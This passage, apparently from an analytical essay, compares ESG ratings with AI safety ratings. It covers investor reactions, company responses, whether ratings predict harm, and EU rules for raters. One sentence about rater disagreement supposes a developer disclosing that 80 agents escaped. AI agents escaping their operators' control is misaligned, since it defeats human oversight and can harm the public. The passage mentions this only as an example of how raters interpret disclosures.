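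The best evidence that investors act on such ratings comes from mutual funds. In March 2016, the research firm Morningstar began rating the sustainability of more than 20,000 funds from one to five globes, based on the companies each fund held. The funds held much the same shares as the month before, so any sudden change in demand probably came from the rating. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, estimated that the rating brought more than $24 billion into funds with five globes and took more than $12 billion out of funds with one.

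The funds held more than $8 trillion, so these flows came to less than half a percent of the total, but they were large for the funds at the top and bottom. Investors mostly ignored the grades in between, and also ignored the more detailed scores that Morningstar published alongside the globes. Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that the highly rated funds later earned better returns, although people in a follow-up experiment expected them to.

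Investors saw the globes on a site they already used to choose funds. Hygiene grades worked in Los Angeles because they, too, appeared where people were making a choice. AI safety grades appear in a long report that few investors would come across while buying shares. Fund investors could also switch between thousands of similar funds, whereas a bank that wants a leading AI model can choose from only a few developers.

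*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2022) compared companies before and after MSCI changed their ratings. Funds with an ESG strategy reduced their holdings in a company after a downgrade and increased them after an upgrade. Share prices fell gradually after a downgrade, and rose more slowly and by less after an upgrade. A limited search found no similar rating-driven demand for any AI safety rating.

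A rating may also need many investors who have already committed to using it. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon note that by 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had signed a commitment to consider ESG issues. No comparable group has committed to using AI safety grades. Even in ESG, demand can fall. Morningstar reported that investors withdrew a net $8.6 billion from sustainable funds worldwide in the first quarter of 2025.

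The transparency index is weak evidence that customers can affect what AI developers disclose. The four companies in it that sell mainly to businesses disclosed far more than the others, particularly about how they built their models, and this may be because their customers ask for the information. But Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and sees little sign of industry-wide incentives. If customers strongly rewarded disclosure, fewer companies would probably have stopped submitting reports.

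### Whether companies improve

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found much weaker effects on company conduct. Companies did not significantly change how much they invested after their ESG rating was upgraded or downgraded. They changed their ESG practices only in governance. A company can often improve its governance score by appointing a director or setting up a committee, whereas cutting a factory's emissions usually takes new equipment.

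AI developers could respond in the same way. In SaferAI's ratings, governance has the most room for quick gains. A company that copied its competitors' best commitments would score 75% in governance, while the median company scores 20%. Some of these commitments would be worth having. For example, an internal auditor could notice that a team had skipped a test. But a developer could also add a committee and an auditor without delaying any releases.

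Chatterji and Toffel's natural experiment is more encouraging. Poorly rated firms with low-cost ways to improve made the most progress, measured by the toxic emissions that firms had to report to the US government, so they had reduced a harm and not merely improved a policy. The two studies used different raters and periods, which may explain why only one found an environmental improvement. KLD, the rater in the older study, listed specific environmental concerns about a company, whereas a downgrade from MSCI may reflect only a change in the company's financial risk or in how its competitors are doing.

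A similar study of AI developers would need an equivalent of those emissions figures, but no government yet publishes a yearly count of each developer's serious incidents using common definitions.

### Whether better ratings mean less harm

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Chatterji, Levine and Toffel tested whether KLD's environmental ratings predicted companies' later pollution and environmental violations. KLD recorded "strengths", such as a good environmental programme, separately from "concerns", such as large emissions or fines. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break more environmental rules, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths predicted neither pollution nor violations. The researchers also found that KLD could have made better predictions with data that was already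 public.

If AI ratings work the same way, a developer's past failures will predict its future harm better than its policies will. Yet the incident record makes up only about 2% of the Future of Life Institute's score, if reviewers weigh indicators equally. The comparison is imperfect because an old factory's emissions are similar from year to year, while a developer can fix the fault behind an incident in weeks and then release a model with new ones. But the KLD result is still a good reason for the institute to publish a separate score for past harm, so that researchers can see which part of the index better predicts future harm.

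In *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) compared the companies in 147 American ESG funds with those in 2,428 other funds. The ESG funds' companies had worse records of complying with labour and environmental laws than companies in other funds run by the same managers. The researchers traced part of the problem to disclosure. Companies that published more about ESG tended to have higher scores, but the scores were not related to violations or actual carbon emissions.

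Company size could account for some of the violations, since large companies publish more and also have more sites for inspectors to visit, so this result doesn't mean that disclosure makes companies worse. But it does show that raters can reward disclosure for years without their scores tracking conduct. AI raters depend on disclosure even more, because ESG raters can at least compare a company's account with government records of spills, injuries and fines.

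More disclosure may not settle disagreements between raters either. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A long report gives raters more to interpret differently, particularly when there is no agreed standard for good performance. One AI safety rater might take a developer's account of 80 escaped agents as evidence of recklessness, and another might take it as evidence of honesty.

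### How far the comparison goes

The two fields differ in ways that affect which ESG findings apply to AI.

| | ESG ratings | AI safety ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | mostly the investors who use the ratings | nonprofits and universities; for certificates, usually the holder |
| Who gets a rating | companies in every industry | AI developers, or one of their documents |
| Companies per rater | 1,665 to 9,662 in 2014 | 9 to 13 |
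| Data | company reports, questionnaires, news, government records | company documents, voluntary surveys, news, benchmarks |
| Outcomes to check against | emissions, injuries and fines in official records | mostly incidents that companies or victims disclose |
| Known users | fund managers and people who buy funds | no fund, insurer or buyer found |
| Rules for raters | EU regulation since July 2026 | none specific to them |

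The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI have no customers to please, because nobody whose money depends on their AI safety grades pays for them. This is a clear advantage over ESG raters, but it also means that no customer checks their work. A fund manager who pays for an ESG rating and loses money on it can complain or go to a competitor, while AI raters mainly hear from the companies they grade.

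AI ratings cover few companies, which makes them harder to test but easier to do thoroughly. SaferAI wrote more than 100,000 words to explain its scores for twelve frameworks. An ESG firm that rates 9,000 companies couldn't explain each score in that much detail, so an investor who doubts one has much less explanation to check.

### Rules for the raters

The European Union has regulated ESG raters since 2 July 2026, under Regulation 2024/3005. A rater that sells its ratings in the EU needs permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority. It must publish its methods and data sources, and state whether a rating covers risks to the company, the company's effects on others, or both. If it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, it must disclose their weights. The regulation also restricts raters' other business that could bias a rating, such as advising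 the companies they rate. It does not prescribe what raters measure or how.

The regulation probably doesn't cover today's AI raters, whatever its definition of social and governance factors might include, because it leaves out nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes. A similar rule for AI raters would still require several changes:

- **Purpose:** Each rater would have to say whose risk it measures. The institute and SaferAI are mainly concerned with harm to the public, and an insurer or investor should know this before using their scores.
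- **Weights:** SaferAI already publishes its weights. The institute lets each reviewer decide, so it could publish the range of reviewers' grades in each domain without naming anyone.
- **Advice to companies:** A strict rule would have made SaferAI choose between advising G42 and scoring it, or give the two jobs to separate teams.
- **Staff interests:** Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took a role at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that they had finalised all the scores by then, that he had no further involvement and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. A rule could require this kind of statement from every rater.
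- **Campaigning:** The institute would have to explain how it keeps its grading separate from its campaigns on AI policy. It could start by no longer scoring companies on whether they endorsed a call to ban superintelligence.

A licensing rule for AI raters could drive out small nonprofits, which might not be able to afford the licences and compliance staff that MSCI can. Losing one of a handful of AI raters would matter more than losing one ESG rater. The EU has lighter requirements for small ESG raters, and an AI rule would need them too. A government could also use licensing to silence a rater that embarrassed a favoured company, so requiring disclosure would be safer than requiring permission.

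The EU's rules would also not establish whether a rating works. A rater could publish its methods, declare every conflict of interest and still give its best grades to the companies that cause the most harm. A rule for AI safety ratings could also require raters to keep old grades public and report each year how the companies at the top and bottom had fared since. With only nine companies, the first few reports would prove little, but readers would see how much evidence the rater had.

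Berg's 2025 article favours standardising what companies disclose and leaving raters free to interpret it. For AI, this would mean common reporting rules and usage figures, which a fair test of the grades would also need. Developers would have to follow these rules, and they can afford to do so more easily than a nonprofit can. The rules would help most if they covered counts and measurements, such as breaches per million hours of use, because these leave raters less room to disagree than a long policy document does.
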